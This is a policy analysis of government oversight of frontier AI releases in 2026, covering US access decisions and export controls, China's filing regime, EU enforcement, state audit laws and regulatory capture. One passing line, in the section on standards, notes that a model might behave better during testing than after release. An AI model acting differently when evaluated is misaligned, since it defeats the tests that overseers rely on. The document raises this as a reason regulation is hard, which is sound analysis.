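On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that these decisions covered Anthropic's Glasswing programme and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. According to Quartz (2026), a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would have central authority over which partners got access to a new model. Both articles repeat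 CNBC's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. The White House said that participation was voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

Better evidence came in the autumn from the messages about trusted partners that the government withheld from Protect Democracy. According to the Bot Mutiny blog's summary, the first is dated 25 June, the day the press reported the request to limit GPT-5.6. The labs learned from the messages who could have a model early, but the names came from their own customer lists, so it seems that the developers proposed partners and officials decided which to accept. This fits CNBC's report much better than it fits the claim that the companies alone make release decisions.

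The June order provides for a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic promised to take part in it. If Gold Eagle is that clearinghouse, choosing a developer's customers goes well beyond sharing reports of software flaws.

Officials have a real reason to look at these lists, because they may know of a foreign firm's ties to a hostile government when the developer doesn't, as they believed they did with the Korean telecoms company. But they can also use this control for other aims. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from US allies in July, and described access to AI as an instrument of American influence.

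Outsiders can now also lobby the officials who control the list. A bank that wants early access to protect its systems, for example, has to persuade them as well as the developer.

### Which steps rested on law

The government relied on export-control law for some of these steps and on requests for the rest.

| Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Testing of both models before launch | Voluntary cooperation |
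| Demand on 12 June to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | None made public |
| Letter of 12 June | Export-control statute and regulations, though lawyers doubt that they cover online use |
| Return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting of controls on 30 June | The same export-control powers |
| Anthropic's promises about future models | Its agreement with Commerce, backed by the threat of new controls |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | None, since OpenAI agreed to a request |
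| Approval of early partners | The June order describes a joint choice by developer and government, but the scheme is voluntary |

Lutnick's letter is the hardest step to classify. If the Commerce Department was worried about foreign users and Americans' loss of access was a side effect, it was using its licensing power for roughly its proper purpose, whether or not a court would have upheld the letter. But the Anthropic source who described the 1 pm call said that officials first wanted both models taken down for everyone, and that the limit on foreigners came only after Anthropic had kept the models running. If that account is right, the department used its formal power over exports as an informal veto over domestic release, which no statute had authorized it to decide.

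## Approval and oversight of AI models in China, the European Union and US states

China comes closer than the United States or Europe to approval regulation for AI. A company there must complete a security assessment and a government filing before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the public. The European Union (EU) lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it can restrict the models later. New York, Illinois and California require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require them to hire auditors.

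| | China | European Union | New York, Illinois, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | The internet regulator and its local offices | Nobody beforehand, but the Commission can restrict a model afterwards | No state body approves releases |
| What happens first? | Consultations and tests with a local office | Developers notify the Commission of their most powerful models | Developers write their own safety frameworks |
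| Who else must agree? | Sometimes a sector regulator, as in health or finance | Nobody | Nobody |
| What does the public see? | Basic details of services that succeeded | A list of the most powerful models and summaries of training data | Safety frameworks and, in Illinois, redacted audits |
| What can a company appeal? | In principle a refusal, but not an unfinished consultation | Commission decisions, in the EU courts | Penalties, in state courts |

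### Filing a generative AI service in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the filing system. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require lawful training data, content consistent with "core socialist values" and a security assessment before public release, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

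The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The rules define neither phrase. In practice, the duty covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including those developed abroad, as Pi, Li and Singh explain in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026).

A generative product needs two filings, which Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) calls "dual filing". The algorithm filing concerns how the service treats its users, and the company can complete it online. The model filing concerns the service's training data and safety measures, and involves dealing with officials in person.

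Before filing a model, the company tests it against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which covers everything from collecting training data to monitoring after release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the standard as recommended, but officials use it as the benchmark for filings, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to get a filing number.

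*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) reports that an earlier version, from 2024, listed 31 risks that companies had to guard against, such as the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. That version also required at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was not supposed to answer and no more than 5% of a set of ordinary ones. Without the 5% limit, a chatbot could have passed by refusing anything that sounded sensitive.

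The company writes up the results in a self-assessment report. It also names an employee responsible for the algorithm and submits its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials at the local CAC office then consult the company and test the model, often in several rounds. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. If they can't, the authorities depend on the company's own account, as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

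A company can avoid the model filing by building its product on a model that someone else has already filed. It then needs only a simpler registration with a local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. This gives app developers a reason to choose an approved Chinese model over a foreign model or one of their own.

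A company that skips the filing process risks a fine, and the CAC may also take down its service, especially if it has many users. App stores check for compliance before they list a product. A store that rejects an app without a filing number is enforcing the regulator's decision, although the developer may never hear from the regulator.

### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had completed the simpler registration. By 30 June 2026, the CAC's totals were 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies sell software in China. Filings therefore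 rose by 240 in six months, slightly more than the 2025 average of 223 per half-year.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) cited much lower numbers, including just 70 large language models by March 2024, as a sign that strict registration can slow innovation. The later growth weakens that argument, but the totals are not good evidence either way because the CAC publishes only its approvals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 988 services were approved out of 1,000 applicants or 5,000.

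The published lists don't show how long approval takes either, because they give a service's name, company, purpose and number but not the date the company applied. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms allow officials 30 working days to process a filing once its materials are complete. The Interim Measures set no separate time limit for the consultations over a model. An official who finds the file incomplete can therefore lawfully extend the wait, much as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

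Individual cases are weak evidence of how long approval usually takes. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) records that Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot fully to the public in September 2023 after filing and approval. That was within weeks of the rules taking effect, but Baidu may have been talking to officials for months beforehand. DeepSeek first appeared on the algorithm list in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. Its early filing may have covered an older service, so the gap isn't a measure of delay.

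### What is known about unofficial guidance in China

Pi and colleagues document that local CAC offices repeatedly consult with a company and test its model before the filing is complete, and that no rule explicitly provides for this. They worked from official documents, guidance and the published lists, and one of them had worked in the Chinese industry. This is good evidence that the step exists, but it doesn't show what officials ask for when they meet a company.

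The consultations presumably give officials bargaining power. A company can't launch until they finish, so it will probably accept requests that go beyond the standard, such as a longer list of blocked keywords. But Pi and colleagues describe no case in which an official demanded something unrelated to safety or content, or in which a rival or another ministry held up a filing. Without such a case, nobody can say how often the consultations work as an informal veto rather than as help with a difficult form.

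Local governments may also want filings to succeed without delay. Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, although Pi and colleagues don't show that the subsidies affect how officials review filings.

The system is easy to change because the filing duties rest mainly on the CAC's own rules. The CAC therefore writes most of the terms and also decides on applications. China's government has had a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that none had been enacted by October 2026.

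### Europe's power to restrict a model after release

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025 developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but doesn't have to wait for a reply.

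The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the Act also lets it require a developer to withdraw a model, recall it or restrict its availability.

Before using Article 93, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. The Act provides for some bargaining, like that between the US government and Anthropic over Fable 5, but the European process ends in a formal decision that the developer can challenge in the EU courts.

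Regulators' inaction kept products off the market during Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops, but under the AI Act inaction leaves a model on sale. Someone who wants a model withdrawn therefore has to persuade the Commission to act, while its developer may only need to prolong discussions with officials.

### Private access to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice

Because the Act's duties are broad, much depends on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it in August 2025.

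Participants could comment on drafts in writing. The experts chairing the working groups invited comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through a survey that closed on 30 March 2025. No later draft was due to go out for general comment.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed in an April 2025 report that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

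The Meta paper is solid evidence of what one company wanted, but it doesn't show that the experts changed the text because of it. To show that, the campaigners would need to match a company's private request to a later change and rule out that others made the same request in the open consultation.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more specific charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. If so, those companies were influencing the text three months after the survey closed, when other participants could no longer respond to them. However, this was an opinion piece, and Nemitz and Oueslati wanted a stricter Code.

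In June 2025, campaigners were also preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting of the Code had conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). A consultancy that sorts a thousand comments for 13 busy experts can affect which ones they notice, even if it proposes none of the Code's wording.

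The industry wasn't satisfied either. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's policy site, complained that the drafting "went off track early in the process" and ignored limits in the Act. Companies may have won changes and still disliked the result. The Commission's description of a process led by independent experts is accurate, but it leaves out who spoke to them or to the Commission in private.

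### The postponement of Europe's high-risk rules

Technology businesses and their customers also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the AI Act. In July 2025 it said it would not do so at that time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU adopted a postponement in 2026. The Commission's new enforcement powers over general-purpose models went ahead.

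The Commission said companies couldn't reasonably comply until the technical standards for high-risk systems were ready, and the standards were late. Still, people from the industry sit on the committees that write them, so this explanation doesn't rule out industry influence. Lobbying clearly came before the change of position, but it is much harder to show that the Commission would have kept the original date without it.

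### How New York's RAISE Act was rewritten

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have let the state sue a developer over a release, but it didn't require developers to get a license first.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the RAISE Act. She couldn't formally edit it, but New York governors negotiate changes through "chapter amendments". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor agrees to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass her changes soon afterwards.

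Hochul opened with a text nearly identical to SB 53, the transparency law California had adopted that September. People who had seen her proposal told Axios that it crossed out the original act and replaced it with California's wording (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Her veto power gave her an advantage in drafting, since legislators who rejected her text risked getting no law.

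The talks stalled while Hochul treated her proposal as her best offer, but legislative leaders then won back some stronger terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul also had reason to avoid a veto, because she would have had to defend it in public. She signed the bill on 19 December "on the basis of this agreement", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her.

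The amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 narrowed New York's RAISE Act to fewer developers and cut the penalties (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*). The maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployments. Legislators secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services, where developers must register and pay a fee, and a requirement that developers report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

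Technology companies lobbied hard in both states during these months, in what the San Francisco Public Press described as a multimillion-dollar campaign. A lawyers' commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) said the companies had led Hochul to temper the bill. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported, citing its sources, that her proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked for, and that the group had preferred some of the original wording.

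Hochul had a formal veto, but it is unclear whether the companies had an informal one, because the negotiations were private. She had her own reason to copy California, since one set of rules is easier for companies to follow than two. Tech:NYC praised this consistency in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). But one of Transformer's sources said that signing Hochul's text would differ little from a veto, because the largest developers already had to follow the same rules in California.

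### What Illinois leaves to private auditors

Illinois adopted a similar transparency law in July 2026, under which a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and assesses the developer's internal controls.

Developers write their own frameworks, so the audits will check companies largely against their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that runs two safety tests falls short of its framework if it promised three, but not if it promised only two, even if a third was badly needed.

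The developer may also remove passages from the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. No provision explicitly entitles either of them to the full text, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

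Neither the auditor nor the attorney general approves a release. A developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a fee before it operates a frontier model in the state, but this registration involves no judgement of the model. An unfavourable audit can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. A company with $500 million in revenue might well prefer paying that to delaying an important product.

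### How California will choose its auditors

California's legislators tried several times to make AI audits compulsory. Early versions of SB 53 and of a law on companion chatbots required them, but the enacted versions didn't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, attributes these failures mainly to the lack of agreed rules on who may audit and how. It relies partly on a letter from business groups that opposed the auditing legislation, so the explanation comes partly from groups with an interest in the outcome.

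Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 2029 only auditors on it may carry out AI audits for compliance with state law. An auditor may not check its own earlier work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The ban on job negotiations addresses the temptation that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organization, for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

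Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but SB 813 gives them an incentive to. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit, although the audit doesn't settle the case. A developer that commissions one will want a report that helps it in court.

SB 813 lets verifiers charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, provided that payment doesn't depend on the result. A company therefore can't pay a bonus for a favourable report, but it can still decline to renew the contract after a harsh one. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each worth $2 million a year for five years. If a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing a $10 million client, a lenient one saves the verifier $3 million on average. Removal from the register would cost it all $30 million. In purely financial terms, the verifier is then better off being honest only if the state has a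 more than 10% chance of catching a lenient report and removing it from the register.

Much therefore depends on the Government Operations Agency, which will run the register and designate the verifiers. An earlier version of SB 813 had a seven-member commission set standards, with two seats for AI businesses and others for an academic, a workers' representative and the attorney general. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't master so many fields, and asked whether their standards would go through the usual public comment procedure. The final text, as published by GovBuddy, has no commission. The agency must instead convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

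The companies thus lost their votes on the standards but still take part in drafting them. Rivals may notice a rule written to suit one of them, but they are less likely to object to a rule that makes audits easier for them all. Smaller auditors could also lose out if the criteria require methods that only established firms can afford. The agency has to publish its criteria and report the working groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders will be able to compare the criteria with the findings.

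On 18 September Newsom moved the agency's deadline for the criteria from January 2028, the date set by the legislature, to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers' offices and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Verifiers who work on site would see far more than those who read a redacted report, but daily contact with the people they judge could make them less impartial.

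## Whether a frontier AI approval body would be exposed to the same influence

No American or European authority can yet refuse a licence for a frontier model, but the United States may create one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have that blocking power. If Congress gave it to an approval body, companies, ministers and rival agencies would have the same reasons to pressure that body as they have to pressure the FDA or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their influence would depend partly on the technology and partly on who makes and buys it.

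### Standards that nobody can yet write down

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let approval regulation work for medicines and checked whether frontier AI met them in 2024.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear unit to regulate | A molecule | A model that its developer or its customers can modify |
| Identifiable firms | Sponsors with compliance departments | A few well-known developers, plus many deployers who know less about the model |
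| Measurable risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large trials | Harms that nobody may have imagined, with no settled way to put odds on them |
| Visible testing | Trials that the regulator follows as they happen | Tests that developers record and disclose unevenly |
| Enforceable limits | Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies make illegal sales difficult | Small or foreign developers might escape notice, though large training runs need data centres that officials could watch |

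Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to a frontier AI approval body. One is enforcing the tests and the limits on release. The other, perhaps more serious, is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

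None of this makes approval impossible. When US drug law began in 1906, officials could act against most medicines only once they were on sale. Officials gained the power to review drugs before sale in the 1930s. In 1962, after long progress in pharmacology and statistics, the law began requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

Without agreed measures, officials have less to point to when someone privately presses them. If the limit for liver damage is 1% of patients and a drug harms 2%, a reviewer can cite those figures to a minister who calls. A reviewer who can say only that a model worried testers in some scenarios has a weaker answer. There is fairly strong evidence that vague standards increase exposure to private influence. When the rules on virus experiments depended on what officials "reasonably anticipated", the staff who wanted to fund the work decided what needed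 review. With Claude Fable 5, the government never published what made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

Congress could remove some of this vagueness by requiring the body to publish its tests and thresholds, but not where scientists lack the necessary measurements. Changes to approved models would create another opening for private influence, because someone would have to decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a new one. Frequent updates would raise this question repeatedly, and developers would want early, private answers.

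### What a month is worth

A hold costs a firm more when its product has less time to earn revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. According to its 2026 data insight on the index, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The mean was also seven weeks, since the 16 completed leads spanned 784 days.

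Two other gaps measure pressure from competitors a US body might not control. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

| Hold | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of the four-month gap to open models | Share of the seven-month gap to Chinese models |
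|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited launch, 13 days | 27% | 11% | 6% |
| Fable 5's controls, 18 days | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Signed order's limit, 30 days | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Draft order's limit, 90 days | 184% | 74% | 42% |

For comparison, a 30-day hold uses up less than 1% of the remaining patent protection of a drug with ten years left. By the method used earlier for the cost of waiting, an official could therefore extract a much larger share of a model's value than of a drug's by holding each for a month.

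Time at the top of an index is only a rough guide to that value, though. Fable 5 scored 161.00, just below the 161.29 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. On Epoch's figures, Fable 5 never led the index, so its 18 days under export controls did not reduce its time at the top, but they still cut Anthropic off from customers who wanted the model. Customers also care about price, reliability and how well a model fits their software, so a model in second place can still earn a lot. A developer whose new model is on hold can also keep selling its old one.

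The leads are also less clear-cut than they look. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even if it falls within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks. Some changes of leader are between models from the same developer, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini after 96 days.

It may be better to compare the length of a hold with a model's whole working life. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing, estimates that this is often 10 to 15 months. A 30-day hold would then take up 7–10% of a model's working life, and a 90-day hold 20–30%. The essay's comparison with the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes from discovery to registration is less convincing, because most of those years go on research and trials. The FDA's target for reviewing most drugs is ten months.

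By any of these measures, speed raises exposure. But much depends on whether the body treats developers alike. If it held every model for 30 days, releases would come a month later but in the same order. If two developers finished equally good models on the same day and the body cleared one after 10 days and the other after 40, the first would have a month without competition from the second. A 30-day hold on the next challenger would also extend an existing leader's 49-day lead to 79 days. Developers would therefore have reason to seek quick reviews of their own models and difficult questions about their rivals' models.

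The same arithmetic applies to the fear that review would let China take the lead. Holding every American model for 30 days would cause a one-time reduction of about a seventh in the average gap between released American and Chinese models. The gap would keep shrinking with each new model only if the holds also slowed development, for example by depriving companies of revenue or of what they learn from users. American developers could still use a held model in their own research during the hold.

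The evidence on speed supports the general mechanism well, since FDA reviewers clearly changed their behaviour around deadlines. For AI, the evidence consists of these estimates and two cases. OpenAI accepted limits it disliked in June, which fits the estimates.

### Evidence that developers hold and findings that officials keep secret

An approval body would get much of its information about a model from the company seeking approval. Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX is the best evidence of how much damage that can do. The problem may be growing in AI. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons harder to understand (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Carpenter and Ezell point out that bank regulators, by contrast, see hundreds of figures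 on each bank every quarter.

However, a formal veto would help with this. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA created much of the knowledge it relies on by requiring drug companies to research how their products worked before selling them. A licensing body could likewise require tests from AI developers, whereas CAISI, the US testing centre, can only request them.

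That power fades after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies but had completed only 26 five years later. An AI approval body that knew this would try to get everything it wanted before release, which is also when a developer will concede the most.

The developer's control over the evidence therefore makes an approval body more exposed to influence, and evidence from aviation strongly supports this. A licensing body would start from a worse position than the FDA but a better one than CAISI.

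Secrecy on security grounds makes influence harder to find and probably easier to exert. An official who drops a finding after a phone call takes little risk if the finding was classified. The government already keeps its threshold for frontier models secret, and CAISI no longer publishes its research. Some of this secrecy is needed to protect the tests. The secrecy is well documented, but nobody has shown that anyone used it to change a result.

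Secrecy also affects which outsiders get heard. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

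This is reassuring about public comments but is weak evidence about private meetings. A company that saved its best evidence for a private meeting would look the same in these data as one that had no evidence. A security-minded body that took no public comments would also lose the channel through which universities and civil society supply the most evidence.

### Few applicants, many other interests and a government that buys

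Perhaps half a dozen companies would submit most of the important applications, which could make the body's work easier. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on having few large firms, since officials can watch them closely. Companies that expect to apply again every few months also have reason to keep a good reputation with the reviewers.

But frequent applicants get to know the staff and may later hire them, as law firms hire patent examiners. Fees also tie regulators to applicants. AI Now criticizes the FDA for having to account for its budget to the companies whose fees support it. If six applicants paid equal shares of an AI body's budget, each would provide about 17% of its income. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists concentrated resources, rapid innovation and companies' superior knowledge among the things that make capture more likely.

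Many people besides the applicants would also press the body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, doctors, banks and media companies, any of which might want a regulator to hold a model back. It adds that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. The small number of applicants could raise or lower the body's exposure to influence, and there is little evidence either way because no such body exists outside China.

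The government's own interest in the models more clearly increases an approval body's exposure to influence. The administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The National Security Agency, which decides which models meet the threshold for review, is part of the Pentagon. A developer negotiating a contract with one office could reasonably wonder whether refusing would affect its review by another office.

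The closest parallel is the 2025 order on nuclear reactors, which lets the Department of Defense largely settle whether designs it has tested are safe. For AI, the conflict of interest is documented, but its effect on any release is disputed, as in the argument over the motive for the Fable 5 order.

### How policy experts saw it in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked policy experts how AI companies were influencing US policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, plus a current and a former congressional staffer. They showed each interviewee a list of channels and asked which ones mattered most. They counted interviews that named a channel, so the numbers say nothing about how well it worked:

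| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or supporting academics | 10 |
| Managing information, mainly by withholding it | 9 |
| Status, since officials defer to experts and like to be near famous executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
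| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy, and most worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant in a business where training a model costs billions.

The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some participants through their own contacts. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Several of the answers also look dated. Only one person mentioned obstruction, but there was almost nothing to obstruct at the time. No one thought that companies were trying to shape the structure of the regulator, whereas in 2026 OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's role. Wei and colleagues also looked for pressure by companies on officials, and left private threats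 out of their discussion as less relevant to the United States, but in June 2026 the government threatened penalties.

Critics of the industry have since described similar channels. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls the companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the study found lobbying, donations, jobs for former policymakers and retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation and amounts to red tape, which is similar to the agenda-setting that the 2024 interviewees described.

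### What works against backroom control

Rival developers watch each other closely and know what to look for. If the body cleared one company's model in a week and another's in a month, the second company would notice. But a rival can also exert influence by raising concerns, as Amazon's warning about Fable 5 showed. And rivals are unlikely to object to a favour that suits them all, such as an easy test.

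The public learned much of what it knows about the 2026 negotiations from journalists. Bloomberg published the letter that shut down Fable 5 within four days, and news outlets reported the limits on GPT-5.6 before the model's release. Leaks can embarrass officials, but they come from people with their own reasons to talk, and none is known to have reversed a decision in these negotiations.

Courts work too slowly to protect a particular release. A developer with a seven-week lead gains little from a judgment in six months. Anthropic negotiated over Fable 5 even though lawyers thought the order was weak, but it did go to court over the supply chain label, which threatened its business for longer. A licensing statute would at least give companies a decision to challenge, and a ruling in one case would bind officials in the next. The essay against an "FDA for AI" also argues that licensing a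 tool that produces speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance. Judges who accepted that argument would restrict the approval body as well as those trying to influence it.

Outside evaluators can give a second opinion that neither side controls, but those who rely on developers for access, and often for money, are a weaker check than they appear. Katie Moussouris publicly criticized the order against Fable 5 after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had chosen to show her. In 10 of the 17 interviews in 2024, interviewees raised the concern that academics depend on developers in this way.

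Public attention has grown quickly. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll after the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of that concern may be about electricity and land, since voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

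Attention makes a quiet favour riskier, but it can also make officials overcautious, as Carpenter argued about the FDA. Leaks have been the most effective of these five checks so far, but they worked only after the event, and only because people inside the government and the companies disagreed.

### Whether formal control would be better

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes licensing but argues that the informal reviews of 2026 were worse. A licensing agency set up by Congress would have to give public reasons, follow known criteria and allow appeals, none of which the White House offered. After another company complained, Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence that it said it had received only verbally. The public learned of the matter through the press.

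The Fable 5 case supports most of this. It fits less well with Cato's conclusion that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in testing, and the order came after the company declined to withdraw a model that was already on sale.

Formal procedure does not guarantee due process, although Cato says that an established process like the FDA's does. The FDA has criteria, advisers and a duty to give reasons, but it kept no official record of many of its contacts with Biogen. Its formal process did leave a trail that investigators could follow afterwards, whereas there are two incompatible accounts of a demand made to Anthropic by telephone. Informal control is also not always slower. The two holds in June lasted 18 and 13 days, far less than a typical drug review.

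A second position is that any licensing power will become political, whatever the procedure. Cato also takes this view, and warns that an "FDA for AI" would punish companies the government dislikes. Past cases give the warning some support. The White House reportedly held back rules before the 2012 election, and President Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner without giving a cause. But these cases show only that politicians often try to influence regulators, not that they always succeed. The staff reviewing TerraPower's reactor, for example, finished early without any known order to drop an objection.

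The Fable 5 order counts against this position, because the government shut down a model for everyone without any licensing power over domestic releases. The lack of that power did not keep politics out of the decision. The GPT-5.6 case gives the opponents of licensing more support. OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the White House and released the model to everyone on 26 June. Under a licensing law, a politically motivated refusal would have made that release illegal, even if the company had been willing to defy the White House.

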